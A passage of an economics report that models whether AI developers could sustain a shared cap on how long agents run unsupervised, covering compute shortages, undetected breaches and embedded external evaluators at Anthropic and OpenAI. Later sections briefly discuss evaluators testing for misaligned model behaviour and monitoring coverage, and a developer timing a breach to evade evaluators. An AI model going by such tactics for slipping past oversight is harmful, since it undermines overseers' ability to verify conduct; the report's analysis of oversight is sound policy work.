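AI developers could treat an established leader in the same way, for instance by letting it keep a larger share of customers. But this can't work when any of them could gain the lead by moving first. At a = 0.07, each of the four developers would have to earn more than 0.27 under the limit to have anything to lose by breaking it. Together they would have to earn more than 1.08, which exceeds the total market size of 1.

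### Leads that fade or stop growing

The reversal depends on a lead that lasts and grows with the market, and many advantages don't do both. Rivals may copy a better agent within months. Switching costs may help the deviator keep its existing customers without helping it attract new ones.

The table shows a developer's overall gain from breaking the limit in the running example, with today's market size set at 100 and δ at 0.8. A negative number means the developer would be worse off breaking the limit.

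| Deviator's lead after rivals respond | No growth | 10% growth | 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −22 | −105 |
| 2% of each later market | 3 | −7 | −57 |
| 5% of each later market | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 7% of each later market | 23 | 30 | 63 |
| 7% of each later market, for four periods only | 12 | −1 | −80 |
| 7% of today's market, in every later period | 23 | 6 | −77 |

Every lead in the table makes deviation worthwhile in a flat market. At 20% growth, deviation is worthwhile only if the lead lasts and amounts to at least 5% of each later market. A 7% lead that ends after four periods isn't enough, because the loss from a market without the limit continues long after the lead ends. A lead confined to today's customers isn't enough either, because they make up a shrinking share of the market.

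Ivaldi and colleagues argue that a firm that breaks an agreement by building a large plant can leave its rivals no choice but to adapt. Collusion may be impossible if demand is constant and plants never wear out. But if demand grows fast enough, a single plant matters less, because firms keep building new ones and can retaliate when they do.

The effect of growth therefore depends on how new customers choose a developer. If they choose independently of existing customers, growth helps to preserve the limit. If they tend to follow existing customers, perhaps because their colleagues already use the leading agent or because it has learned from more users, growth enlarges the lead and may help to break the limit.

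### Racing for the whole market

Some developers may hope to gain much more than a few percentage points. In the AI-race game by Fernández Domingos and Han, playing unsafe helps a player reach the final prize first. A lasting lead can represent the chance of such a prize.

Suppose that breaking the limit gives a developer a probability x of taking the whole market permanently from the next period on. If it succeeds, it earns 1 in each later period instead of 0.20, so its expected extra share is 0.8x. This replaces a in the formula for T and exceeds 0.05 when x is above 6.25%. A developer that believed it had a one-in-fifteen chance of taking the whole market would therefore break the limit, and growth would strengthen its motive.

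This prize has the opposite effect from the one in the innovation model because the developer can improve its chance of winning by breaking the limit. If a single breakthrough were likely to decide the market but an autonomy limit did not affect who achieved it, growth would still favour restraint.

The race game also includes the risk that the winner suffers a setback, which makes growth less likely to undermine the limit. If a developer thought that half of such victories would end in ruin and leave it with nothing, its chance of success would have to be at least about twice as high before growth made the limit harder to sustain.

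### How long leads last in practice

The figures on open-weight models suggest that rivals soon match most leads in capability. If a period is a month, the temporary lead in the table lasts as long as Epoch AI's average gap of four months between closed and open developers. Closed developers with similar resources may catch up with one another sooner. If a developer broke the limit and gained only a better agent for a few months, it would be in the part of the table where growth helps developers keep to the limit.

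But a leader can also renew its lead before it runs out. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If income and experience from one generation of agents helped a developer build the next, a series of short leads could have the same effect as a lasting one. User data could help in this way. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area that closed laboratories could dominate, potentially by training their models directly on user feedback. A developer whose agents worked unsupervised for longer would see more of how long tasks go wrong, though it would need permission to learn from its customers' work.

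When models have similar capability, customers can change supplier, but they may still stay. Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a common index at 60% of the price, so a customer who stays with the leader must value those few points highly or find it troublesome to leave. Rewriting an agent's instructions for another model may take little time, but testing whether a new agent can safely run for hours inside a company's systems could take much longer. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically, which suggests that trust builds with use, and some of that trust may not transfer to a rival's product. Autonomy could therefore tie customers to a supplier more strongly than a chat service does, because they must trust the agent more.

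A research lead could grow fastest, and whether a developer can win one by breaking the limit depends on what the limit covers. If it applies only to agents sold to customers, every developer can already use unrestricted agents in its own laboratories, so breaking the limit brings no direct research advantage. A limit that also covered internal research would protect against more dangers, but it would be harder to sustain because the first developer to break it might improve its next model, use that model to speed up its research further, and be permanently ahead by the time its rivals responded.

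## What changes when computing capacity is scarce?

In most of the models so far, a deviator can serve every customer it attracts, and its rivals can take on any number of customers when they respond. Neither is realistic if developers are short of computing capacity, the processing power that runs their agents.

A shortage of computing capacity has two opposite effects on a developer's incentive to break the limit. The developer gains less from breaking it, because it has to turn some customers away. But it also loses less later, because its rivals can't take on enough customers to hurt it, and prices stay high while everyone's capacity is fully used.

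In the running example, the deviator's share before its rivals respond, d, is 0.40. If a shortage cuts d to 0.30, T falls from 3 to 0.05/0.05 = 1. If the shortage also raises w, each developer's share once all have lifted the limit, from 0.20 to 0.24, T rises to 0.05/0.01 = 5. In a flat market, where F is 4, the limit holds easily if the shortage affects only d, but fails if the shortage also raises w above 0.2375.

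### Random surges

Staiger and Wolak's *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty* (1992) adds capacity to Rotemberg and Saloner's model of independent demand shocks. In each period, two firms choose their capacity before they know how strong demand will be. They then observe demand and each other's capacity, and set prices. Capacity lasts only one period.

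If demand is so strong that the two firms together can't serve everyone at the monopoly price, neither gains by undercutting, because it is already selling all it can. This can reverse Rotemberg and Saloner's result, making weak demand the danger, because it leaves firms with idle capacity that they could use to serve a rival's customers. Staiger and Wolak find that with a little idle capacity, both firms lower their prices together and market shares stay stable, but with a lot, they may undercut each other, which makes market shares unstable.

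An autonomy limit could follow the same pattern. Suppose the average market size is 100 and δ is 0.8, so a developer that breaks the limit in any period later loses 0.05 × 4 × 100 = 20. In a slack period with a market size of 80, it has enough spare computing capacity to take 0.40 of the market, which gains it 0.15 × 80 = 12. In a busy period with a market size of 150, it has capacity to take only 0.30 and gains 0.05 × 150 = 7.5. Both gains are smaller than the later loss, so the limit holds. With unlimited computing capacity, the developer would gain 0.15 × 150 = 22.5 in the busy period, and the limit would fail.

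Fabra points out that capacity also determines how severely rivals can punish a firm that breaks the agreement. This model leaves out how that punishment varies with demand, because when demand shocks are independent, a firm expects the same punishment whether demand is high or low today.

### Shortages over a demand cycle

Fabra gave each firm in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model a fixed capacity of k units, which it can produce at no cost. A firm that deviates in a given period gains

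G = pᵐ × min(Dᵐ, k) − πᵐ/n,

where pᵐ is the monopoly price, Dᵐ is the quantity customers buy at that price, and πᵐ is the industry's monopoly profit. The deviator serves either the whole market or as much of it as its capacity allows, and gives up its usual share of the profit. In each later period, it loses

L = πᵐ/n − πʳ,

where πʳ is the most it can earn while its rivals punish it. They sell all they can at a price of zero, and the deviator charges the remaining customers whatever price earns it most. If the rivals can serve everyone, πʳ is zero, and the loss grows with demand. If they can't, πʳ also grows with demand, and when capacity is tight enough it grows faster than the collusive profit. The punishment then hurts less in a large market than in a small one.

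Fabra proves that the loss has two capacity thresholds. Throughout the cycle, the loss is larger in periods of higher demand if k is above the upper threshold, and smaller in those periods if k is below the lower one. The gain also has two thresholds, which work the same way. A single critical capacity, k*, lies within the range that these thresholds span. If k is above k*, collusion is hardest to sustain at the peak or while demand is falling, as Haltiwanger and Harrington found. If k is below k*, collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is about to rise, because a deviator will be punished in busy periods, when its rivals have little spare capacity.

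The table applies her formulas to four firms that face a demand cycle from one of her examples. Customers buy θ − p units at price p, and θ rises from 160 to 200 and falls back in steps of 10. One firm would need 100 units of capacity to serve the whole market at the peak.

| Capacity per firm | Gain, low demand | Gain, peak | Loss per period, low demand | Loss per period, peak | T if demand stayed at its peak | Hardest time |
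|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,800 | 7,500 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 3.0 | peak or falling demand |
| 60 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1.5 | peak or falling demand |
| 45 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,444 | 1,444 | 1.4 | the changeover, k* |
| 30 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 5.0 | rising demand |

Here the gain and the loss happen to have the same thresholds, about 41 and 49 units. In Fabra's other examples, where demand has a different shape or the cycle is lopsided, k* ranges from about 45 to 81 units.

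A moderate shortage of capacity makes collusion easier, with T falling from 3 to about 1.4, but a severe shortage makes it harder. The effect reverses well before customers have to queue. At k = 45, the four firms could produce 180 units but sell only 100 at the peak. Capacity still matters because, if collusion broke down and the price fell close to zero, far more people would want the product.

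Developers could be in a similar position. An agent that stops for approval every few minutes uses less computing power than one that works through the night. Developers that easily meet demand while the limit is in place might therefore run short of computing power as soon as they all lifted it. Prices would then stay high, and w would be close to 1/n.

### When firms choose their capacity

Fabra takes capacity as given. In *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, Knittel and Lepore (2006) let two firms choose capacity once, before a repeating demand cycle begins. They find that the result depends on the cost of capacity.

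If capacity is expensive, the firms hold little of it, so neither could gain much by cheating, but neither could punish the other severely when demand is high. For the same level of demand, the collusive price is then generally lower while demand is rising than while it is falling, the reverse of Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. If capacity is cheap, the firms hold more than they need because the excess makes the threat of a price war more severe, and their result holds again. At costs in between, the pattern can change within the cycle.

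In their example with a straight-line demand curve, the gain from cheating and the loss in a later period with the same demand are both largest when the firms are using half their joint capacity. Both fall to zero at full capacity, but the loss shrinks faster, so the gain is twice the loss at half capacity and seven times the loss at seven-eighths.

Firms also need to be more patient when capacity is expensive. In Knittel and Lepore's numerical examples, sustaining monopoly prices throughout the cycle requires a δ of at least about 0.64 when capacity is cheapest and about 0.94 when it is extremely expensive. The results still hold if firms can change their capacity later, provided that doing so takes time and has a large enough fixed cost. Building a data centre meets both conditions, but renting chips for a few months may not.

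The model also fits AI developers less well because its firms collude on capacity as well as price, whereas developers with a shared autonomy limit would presumably still compete for chips. Knittel and Lepore calculate that when capacity is cheap, the profits of firms that collude on price alone fall steeply once δ drops below 0.56, while firms that collude on both still earn close to the monopoly profit.

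Competition for capacity can even make patience an obstacle to collusion. In the model in *Cartel Formation With Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty* (Paha, 2013), patient firms whose capacity wears out quickly race to build enough to dominate the market. They end up with very unequal capacities, which may make collusion impossible to sustain.

### Shortage now, plenty later

A developer's gain from breaking an autonomy limit depends on how much computing power it has now, and the later loss depends on how much everyone has afterwards. The table shows how different combinations would affect the running example in a flat market, using illustrative values of d and w.

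| Computing capacity now | Computing capacity later | d | w | T | Does the limit hold now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarce | ample | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | yes |
| scarce | scarce | 0.30 | 0.24 | 5 | no |
| ample | ample | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 | yes |
| ample | scarce | 0.40 | 0.24 | 15 | no |
| glut | glut | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2.5 | yes |
| glut | ample | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5 | no |

The limit is easiest to sustain during a shortage that developers expect to end, and hardest when they expect a shortage to begin, because a developer with spare computers could break the limit now and win customers whom its rivals would later lack the computers to win back.

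Demand growth helps less if computing capacity doesn't keep up. At 10% growth a period, F is 7.3, which is enough for a limit with a T of 5. But if demand outgrows capacity and pushes w above about 0.243, the limit fails despite the growth.

If developers overbuild, the resulting glut raises d and lowers w. Much of their spending on computing power is fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has committed to paying for capacity while its customers can leave at any time. A developer that must pay for idle chips has a strong reason to put them to use, and lifting the limit would be one way to do so. But once every developer had lifted it, they would all have idle chips to use and would probably cut prices, making the punishment more severe.

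Whether idle capacity weakens or strengthens collusion depends on how long the glut lasts. In Staiger and Wolak's model, capacity lasts only one period, so idle capacity makes cheating more tempting without making the punishment worse, and collusion breaks down. In Paha's model, capacity can be durable and low demand can persist. Firms then expect fierce competition to last a long time if they don't collude, which makes a cartel more attractive even though it earns less than it would in good times.

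Paha's count of real cases suggests that gluts and cartels occur together. The European Commission named excess capacity in 13 of its 41 cartel decisions between 2001 and 2010. Makers of hydrogen peroxide had built plants for a rise in demand that never came. In citric acid, one firm's expansion helped push prices down by about 45% between 1985 and 1990, and the producers formed a cartel in 1991. These cases can't show how often a glut destroyed collusion, because industries where that happened would be less likely to appear in the sample.

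There are also reasons to expect less from a glut. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* argues that large cartels can't last when excess capacity is high, because a firm must both want to belong to the cartel and be afraid to cheat. *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013) reports pricing experiments with two or three sellers in which extra capacity lowered prices by less than the standard theory predicts. If the same is true of agents, a glut would lower w by less than the theory implies.

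### How short of computing power are agent developers?

For most of 2026, at least one leading developer couldn't meet demand. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying Anthropic customers were running into usage limits and outages. It added that AI laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know demand. Firms in Staiger and Wolak's model do the same. According to GMT8 Press' *Sweet burden! Explosive demand growth triggers a shortage of computing power*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but first-quarter revenue and usage had grown 80-fold at an annual rate.

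The shortage continued into October, when Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That spending included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which provided capacity faster but cost much more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

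Other developers seem to have been less short of computing capacity than Anthropic. Nick Patience reported that in a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These figures probably overstate the shortage, because the question also covered the allowances in customers' plans, which a developer with plenty of chips might still limit to make people pay more.

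Unequal shortages make an autonomy limit harder to sustain. A developer with spare computers could still take 0.40 by lifting the limit, while rivals with no spare computers could do little in return. If that developer therefore expected w to be 0.24, its T would be 15. Based on the survey's figures, Google and OpenAI would be closer to that developer's position than Anthropic would.

Developers are adding capacity rapidly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Based on announced deals, 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes that lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

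Construction may be a bigger constraint. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits and is running, and mentions reports that less capacity will come online over the next year than expected. Patience notes that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the supplier Lambda after it missed a deadline.

Since mid-October, there have also been signs that the shortage is easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also rents out Nvidia chips, cut its rates for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–$12. Anthropic chose not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips. JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

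For most of 2026, it was almost impossible to rent chips for less than three years, because AI laboratories and large cloud companies had reserved most of them for five years or more. *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026), published by 快科技, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as reporting that by early December a buyer could book up to 20,000 units of one of Nvidia's best chips for use from February 2027. A developer that broke the shared limit could therefore rent much of the capacity it needed after waiting about two months. Elon Musk replied that large clusters were still getting more expensive and that SpaceX urgently needed more capacity.

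SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Google but also rents chips to them, on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. If a rival broke the limit, a developer in this position could in principle take back its chips, which would punish the rival far more harshly than abandoning the limit itself. But the developer would lose the rent, and competition authorities might well object.

### Which model fits best

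Knittel and Lepore's model with expensive capacity best describes the market of 2026. Developers committed to capacity in advance, spent a large part of their revenue on it, and couldn't add much quickly. They also expected demand to grow. Staiger and Wolak's model rules this out by assuming independent demand shocks, though it is still useful for studying a sudden rush in demand. If this is right, developers in 2026 had less to gain by breaking a limit than models that leave out capacity suggest, but expected growth also did less to protect the limit.

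The evidence that scarce capacity reduced the gain from lifting the limit is fairly strong, at least for Anthropic, which could hardly have served many new customers. Lifting the limit could still have been profitable for a developer whose chips were all in use, if customers would pay more per hour of computing for an agent that works unsupervised. The developer would have replaced less profitable work instead of adding customers. The pricing models leave out this possibility because they assume that every unit sells at the same price.

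The evidence for a milder punishment is weaker. If scarcity protected developers from competition, the price of using their models should have held steady. Parekh reports that Anthropic's prices per token, the unit of text developers charge for, fell by 49% between late August and late November, while the rent for one common Nvidia chip rose by 48%. Newer models may need less computing power for each token, so the fall doesn't prove that competition was fierce, but it doesn't support the idea that w was close to 1/n either.

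Chips are likely to be easier to get in 2027, and Fabra's case of ample capacity may then describe the market better. A developer that broke the limit could serve more of the customers it attracted, but its rivals could also respond fully. Developers would again have most reason to break the limit when they expected demand to fall. SemiAnalysis expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips to fall by 28% in 2028. If demand for agents fell at the same time, developers would have idle chips and less future profit to lose by breaking the limit.

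## What changes when firms cannot see whether a rival has broken the limit?

So far, this report has assumed that every developer notices immediately when a rival breaks the limit. Some breaches, such as a private deal with one large customer, would be much harder to notice. A developer might see only that its own sales had fallen, which could also happen because customers were spending less.

George Stigler drew attention to the problem of undetected cheating in price cartels in 1964, and Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled it in 1984. In their model, firms retaliate after a bad period even though nobody has cheated, because otherwise firms could cheat safely.

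### Retaliation when nobody has cheated

In Green and Porter's model, firms choose how much to produce but can't see one another's output. Demand varies unpredictably, so a low market price could mean either weak demand or overproduction by a rival. As Rojas explains in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, the firms hold back output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before holding back again.

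Ivaldi and colleagues use a simpler version by Jean Tirole, in which two firms set prices and each sees only its own price and sales. In each period, there is a chance q that demand vanishes and neither firm sells anything. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it.

If the firms ignored such periods, each could undercut the other and let it blame bad luck. Instead, they charge the monopoly price until a firm sells nothing, charge no more than cost for the next N periods, and then return to the monopoly price. Let M be the industry's profit at the monopoly price when demand is normal. Each firm's expected discounted profit, V, is then

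V = (1 − q)(M/2 + δV) + qδ^(N+1)V.

The first term covers a normal period. The second covers a slump, after which the firms earn nothing for N periods. A firm that undercuts its rival earns the whole of M if demand is normal, but a price war is then certain, so it expects (1 − q)M + δ^(N+1)V. Colluding is at least as good if

δ(1 − δ^N)V ≥ M/2.

The left-hand side is what the cheater loses in a price war, and the right-hand side is what it gains from winning the extra half of the market. Longer price wars deter cheating more strongly, but slumps also trigger them, so the firms do best with the shortest price war that still deters cheating. For δ = 0.8, the formulas give these results.

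| Chance of a slump each period | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of periods in a price war | Expected profit lost to price wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 17% | 13% |
| 20% | 3 periods | 38% | 28% |
| 30% | 5 periods | 60% | 45% |

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, even the threat of a permanent price war isn't enough to deter cheating if the chance of a slump (q) is above 37.5%. In general, two firms need a δ of at least 1/(2(1 − q)), compared with 0.5 when there are no slumps.

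Because the threat of a price war deters cheating, both firms know that each bad period was caused by a slump rather than cheating. They start a price war anyway, because a firm that expected its rival to overlook bad periods would cheat. In this model, price wars are part of how a successful cartel works, although Rojas notes that economists once took them as a sign that a cartel had failed.

### Slumps and surges

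Restraint weakens during a surge in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, where firms see both demand and each other's prices, but breaks down after a slump in Green and Porter's, where firms see neither. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms resume full restraint as soon as the surge ends, whereas Green and Porter's keep competing for the full N periods, even if demand recovers earlier.

Rojas points out that the two theories are compatible, although one seems to predict more collusion in booms and the other more in recessions. They apply to markets that differ in what firms know. Both could apply to the same developers if rivals could observe compliance with some parts of an autonomy limit but not others.

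In Green and Porter's model, a slump interrupts cooperation only if firms could mistake it for cheating. If every developer could see that demand had fallen across the market, none would have reason to suspect a rival. The limit might still fail if developers expected demand to fall further, as in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model.

### What rivals can see

Rivals can easily check a developer's publicly available products. They can subscribe to its agent, leave it running overnight and see whether it stops for approval. They can also read its documentation and published policies. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Code's new default permissions a week before it began applying them. If a limit covers only released products and their default settings, rivals would probably discover a breach within days, and Green and Porter's problem would hardly arise.

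Developers know much less about their rivals' custom deployments. A developer that loses a large customer may not know whether a rival offered an agent without the limit, charged less or had a better model, or whether the customer cut its budget.

Agents that a developer uses inside its own company are harder still to observe. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before a model's release. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. Rivals can't learn about internal use or these procedures by testing the finished product. They might notice only that the developer's next model arrived surprisingly early, which could also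 be due to better research.

Even a visible change can be hard to interpret if developers haven't defined the limit precisely. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would fall within the spirit of tacit collusion on price. Developers could similarly disagree about whether an agent breaks the limit if it asks a person to approve a whole plan once, then works alone for six hours.

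### How growth hides a deviation

In the running example, a developer that breaks the limit raises its share of market size from 0.25 to 0.40. If it takes the extra 0.15 equally from its three rivals, each of them falls to 0.20. In a flat market of 100, a rival's profit drops from 25 to 20, which is hard to overlook. But if the market grows by 25% in the same period, the rival still earns 25, and with 40% growth it earns 28. So all four developers may report rising sales while one of them is breaking the limit.

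Growth hides the deviation only if developers are unsure how fast the market is growing. If they knew it had grown by 25%, each would expect to earn about 31 and would wonder why it had earned only 25. But rapid growth is hard to forecast, and Anthropic's growth in early 2026 far exceeded its plans. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that firms can detect cheating more easily, and with less data, in a stable market.

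Suppose developers consider any growth rate between 0% and 50% equally likely. If everyone keeps the limit, each earns between 25 and 37.5. If one developer breaks it, each of the others earns between 20 and 30. Only a profit below 25 proves that someone has broken the limit, and a violation produces one only half the time. Developers could instead retaliate whenever they earned less than 30. They would then catch every violation, but would also retaliate in 40% of the periods when everyone had kept the limit.

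If developers retaliate only when they can prove a deviation, and the chance that they can is c, the limit holds if c × F is at least T. With δ = 0.8, steady growth of 10% a period raises F from 4 to 7.3, so the limit holds as long as developers would detect at least 41% of deviations. Growth more than offsets the imperfect detection if they would detect more than about 55%. Below that, c × F is less than 4, so the limit is weaker than it would be in a flat market where every deviation was detected.

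Figures on market share would help, because a deviation cuts each rival's share from 25% to 20% however fast the market grows. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, a cheater is easier to identify from data on individual firms than from industry totals, but even detailed data may be of little use if they arrive late. A fall in share wouldn't prove a deviation, since a rival can also win customers by releasing a better model.

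### How quickly rivals respond

Rivals must notice a deviation before they can match it. Suppose developers discount profit at 25% a year, so δ is 0.8 for a one-year period. If rivals need only a quarter to notice and match, δ becomes 0.8^(1/4), or about 0.946, and F is about 17 instead of 4. T remains 3 because the deviator's gain and its later losses are both now measured per quarter.

The table shows how response time affects the running example when demand is constant. The fourth column assumes that developers detect every deviation and never suspect one wrongly. The last column assumes that they detect every deviation but sometimes suspect one wrongly, and that they then lift the limit permanently.

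| Time to notice and match | δ over that time | F | Shortest suspension of the limit that deters deviation | Highest tolerable chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.98 | 53 | 4 months | 24% a month |
| 1 quarter | 0.95 | 17 | 1 year | 21% a quarter |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 4 | 7 years | 6% a year |
| 15 months | 0.76 | 3.1 | about 16 years | 1% per 15 months |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 1.8 | none | none |

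If rivals respond to a breach within a quarter, the limit could survive a permanent fall in demand of up to 83%, compared with 25% when they take a year. Developers could also use a milder punishment, lifting the limit for one year instead of seven.

Slow detection removes this advantage, even when rivals are ready to act. If rivals took a year to discover a deviation and three more months to match it, the total delay would be 15 months and the limit would barely hold. It would fail if the delay reached 16 months.

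False alarms reduce the effective discount factor from δ to δ(1 − q), where q is now the chance of a false alarm in each period. Developers that respond within a quarter can tolerate about one false alarm every five quarters, while those that need a year can tolerate only one every 16 years. But a developer that reacts to each month's sales will probably raise more false alarms than one that waits for a year of figures. Responding quickly to a published product change is therefore much safer than responding quickly to a month of disappointing sales.

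Customers can slow retaliation too. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the American government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among suppliers. Because each contract was larger, a supplier had more to gain by undercutting its rivals, and those rivals had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. Companies that sign multi-year contracts for AI agents could weaken an autonomy limit in the same way.

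### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems could observe much of what rivals can't. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators work permanently inside each leading company. He called such access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow AI development (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

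Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

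Earlier terms were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely but redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

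That second review gives some idea of what access can reveal. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Rivals thus learned something about AI use inside Anthropic that they could not have learned by testing its products.

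They learned it late, though. METR's review, published on 5 November, assessed the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July. If rivals took almost four months to learn of a deviation and three more to match it, F would be about 7. The limit in the running example would still hold, but with much less to spare than at 17.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2025, OpenAI required assessors to get its written approval before publishing (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). A year later, it relaxed those terms for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors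 disclose them. The delay may make users safer, but it would also give a firm that had broken the limit more time before rivals responded.

The details differ between the four:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.
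- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks of access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it controls the content of its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
- METR plans to assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and also the company's monitoring of its models.
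- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Could rivals rely on these reports?

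The evaluators look for dangerous behaviour by models, not for breaches of an agreement between companies. To support a shared limit, they would have to check how long agents run without approval, both inside each company and for its largest customers, and tell rivals promptly. Transluce's terms would prevent it from reporting publicly on internal models, which are the ones rivals know least about. The pilots at OpenAI are also short, so a developer could wait for the evaluators to leave before breaking the limit.

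Apollo's right to report a refusal could be more useful than it looks. A developer that was keeping the limit would normally want to confirm it, so a refusal would make rivals suspicious. But a compliant developer might refuse in order to protect a commercial secret. Rivals would then face Green and Porter's problem, with an ambiguous refusal in place of an ambiguous fall in sales.

A single evaluator working at several companies could tell each whether the others were keeping the limit, without revealing their secrets. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models.

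Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority there that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its lack of authority would matter less for a shared limit than for regulation, because rivals would punish violations themselves and would notice if a developer suddenly expelled its evaluators. But its lack of independence could matter more, since a favourable report reassures rivals only if they trust the evaluator.

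Evaluators also need a specific claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A cap on unsupervised run time would be easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, because an evaluator with complete logs could compare each session's length with the cap.

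## What have industry data and laboratory experiments found?

Economists have tested these models on price cartels, some of them legal, and on students playing firms in laboratory experiments. AI developers clearly differ from both, but the tests address questions that matter for an autonomy limit, especially whether a temporary surge in demand makes restraint harder to sustain and whether steady growth makes it easier. The evidence on surges is fairly favourable to the theory, but most of the evidence on growth is not.

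### Cement, cars and railroads

When Rotemberg and Saloner proposed that collusion weakens in booms, the usual view was that price wars happen in recessions. F. M. Scherer, who wrote a well-known textbook on industrial organisation, had singled out cement as an industry whose cartel repeatedly broke up in slumps. Rotemberg and Saloner therefore compared the price of cement, relative to other prices, with American national output from 1947 to 1981.

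In years when output grew one percentage point faster, cement's relative price growth was 0.44 to 0.88 points lower, depending on the price index and statistical method. The relative price rose in the recession years of 1954 and 1958 and fell in 1955 and 1959. Scherer's account would suggest the opposite, but this pattern doesn't prove collusion. Rotemberg and Saloner concede that they had no full model of the industry and left out plant capacity. Cement's relative price would also fall in a boom if firms seldom changed their prices while other prices rose.

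American car production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the year after. The economist Timothy Bresnahan found that a model of competitive pricing fitted the 1955 data, while a model of collusion fitted 1954 and 1956. National output fell by 1% in 1954, grew by 7% in 1955 and grew by 2% in 1956. The carmakers seem to have behaved like developers that suspend an all-or-nothing limit during a surge in demand and restore it afterwards. However, this is a single episode, and lower prices must account for some of the extra sales.

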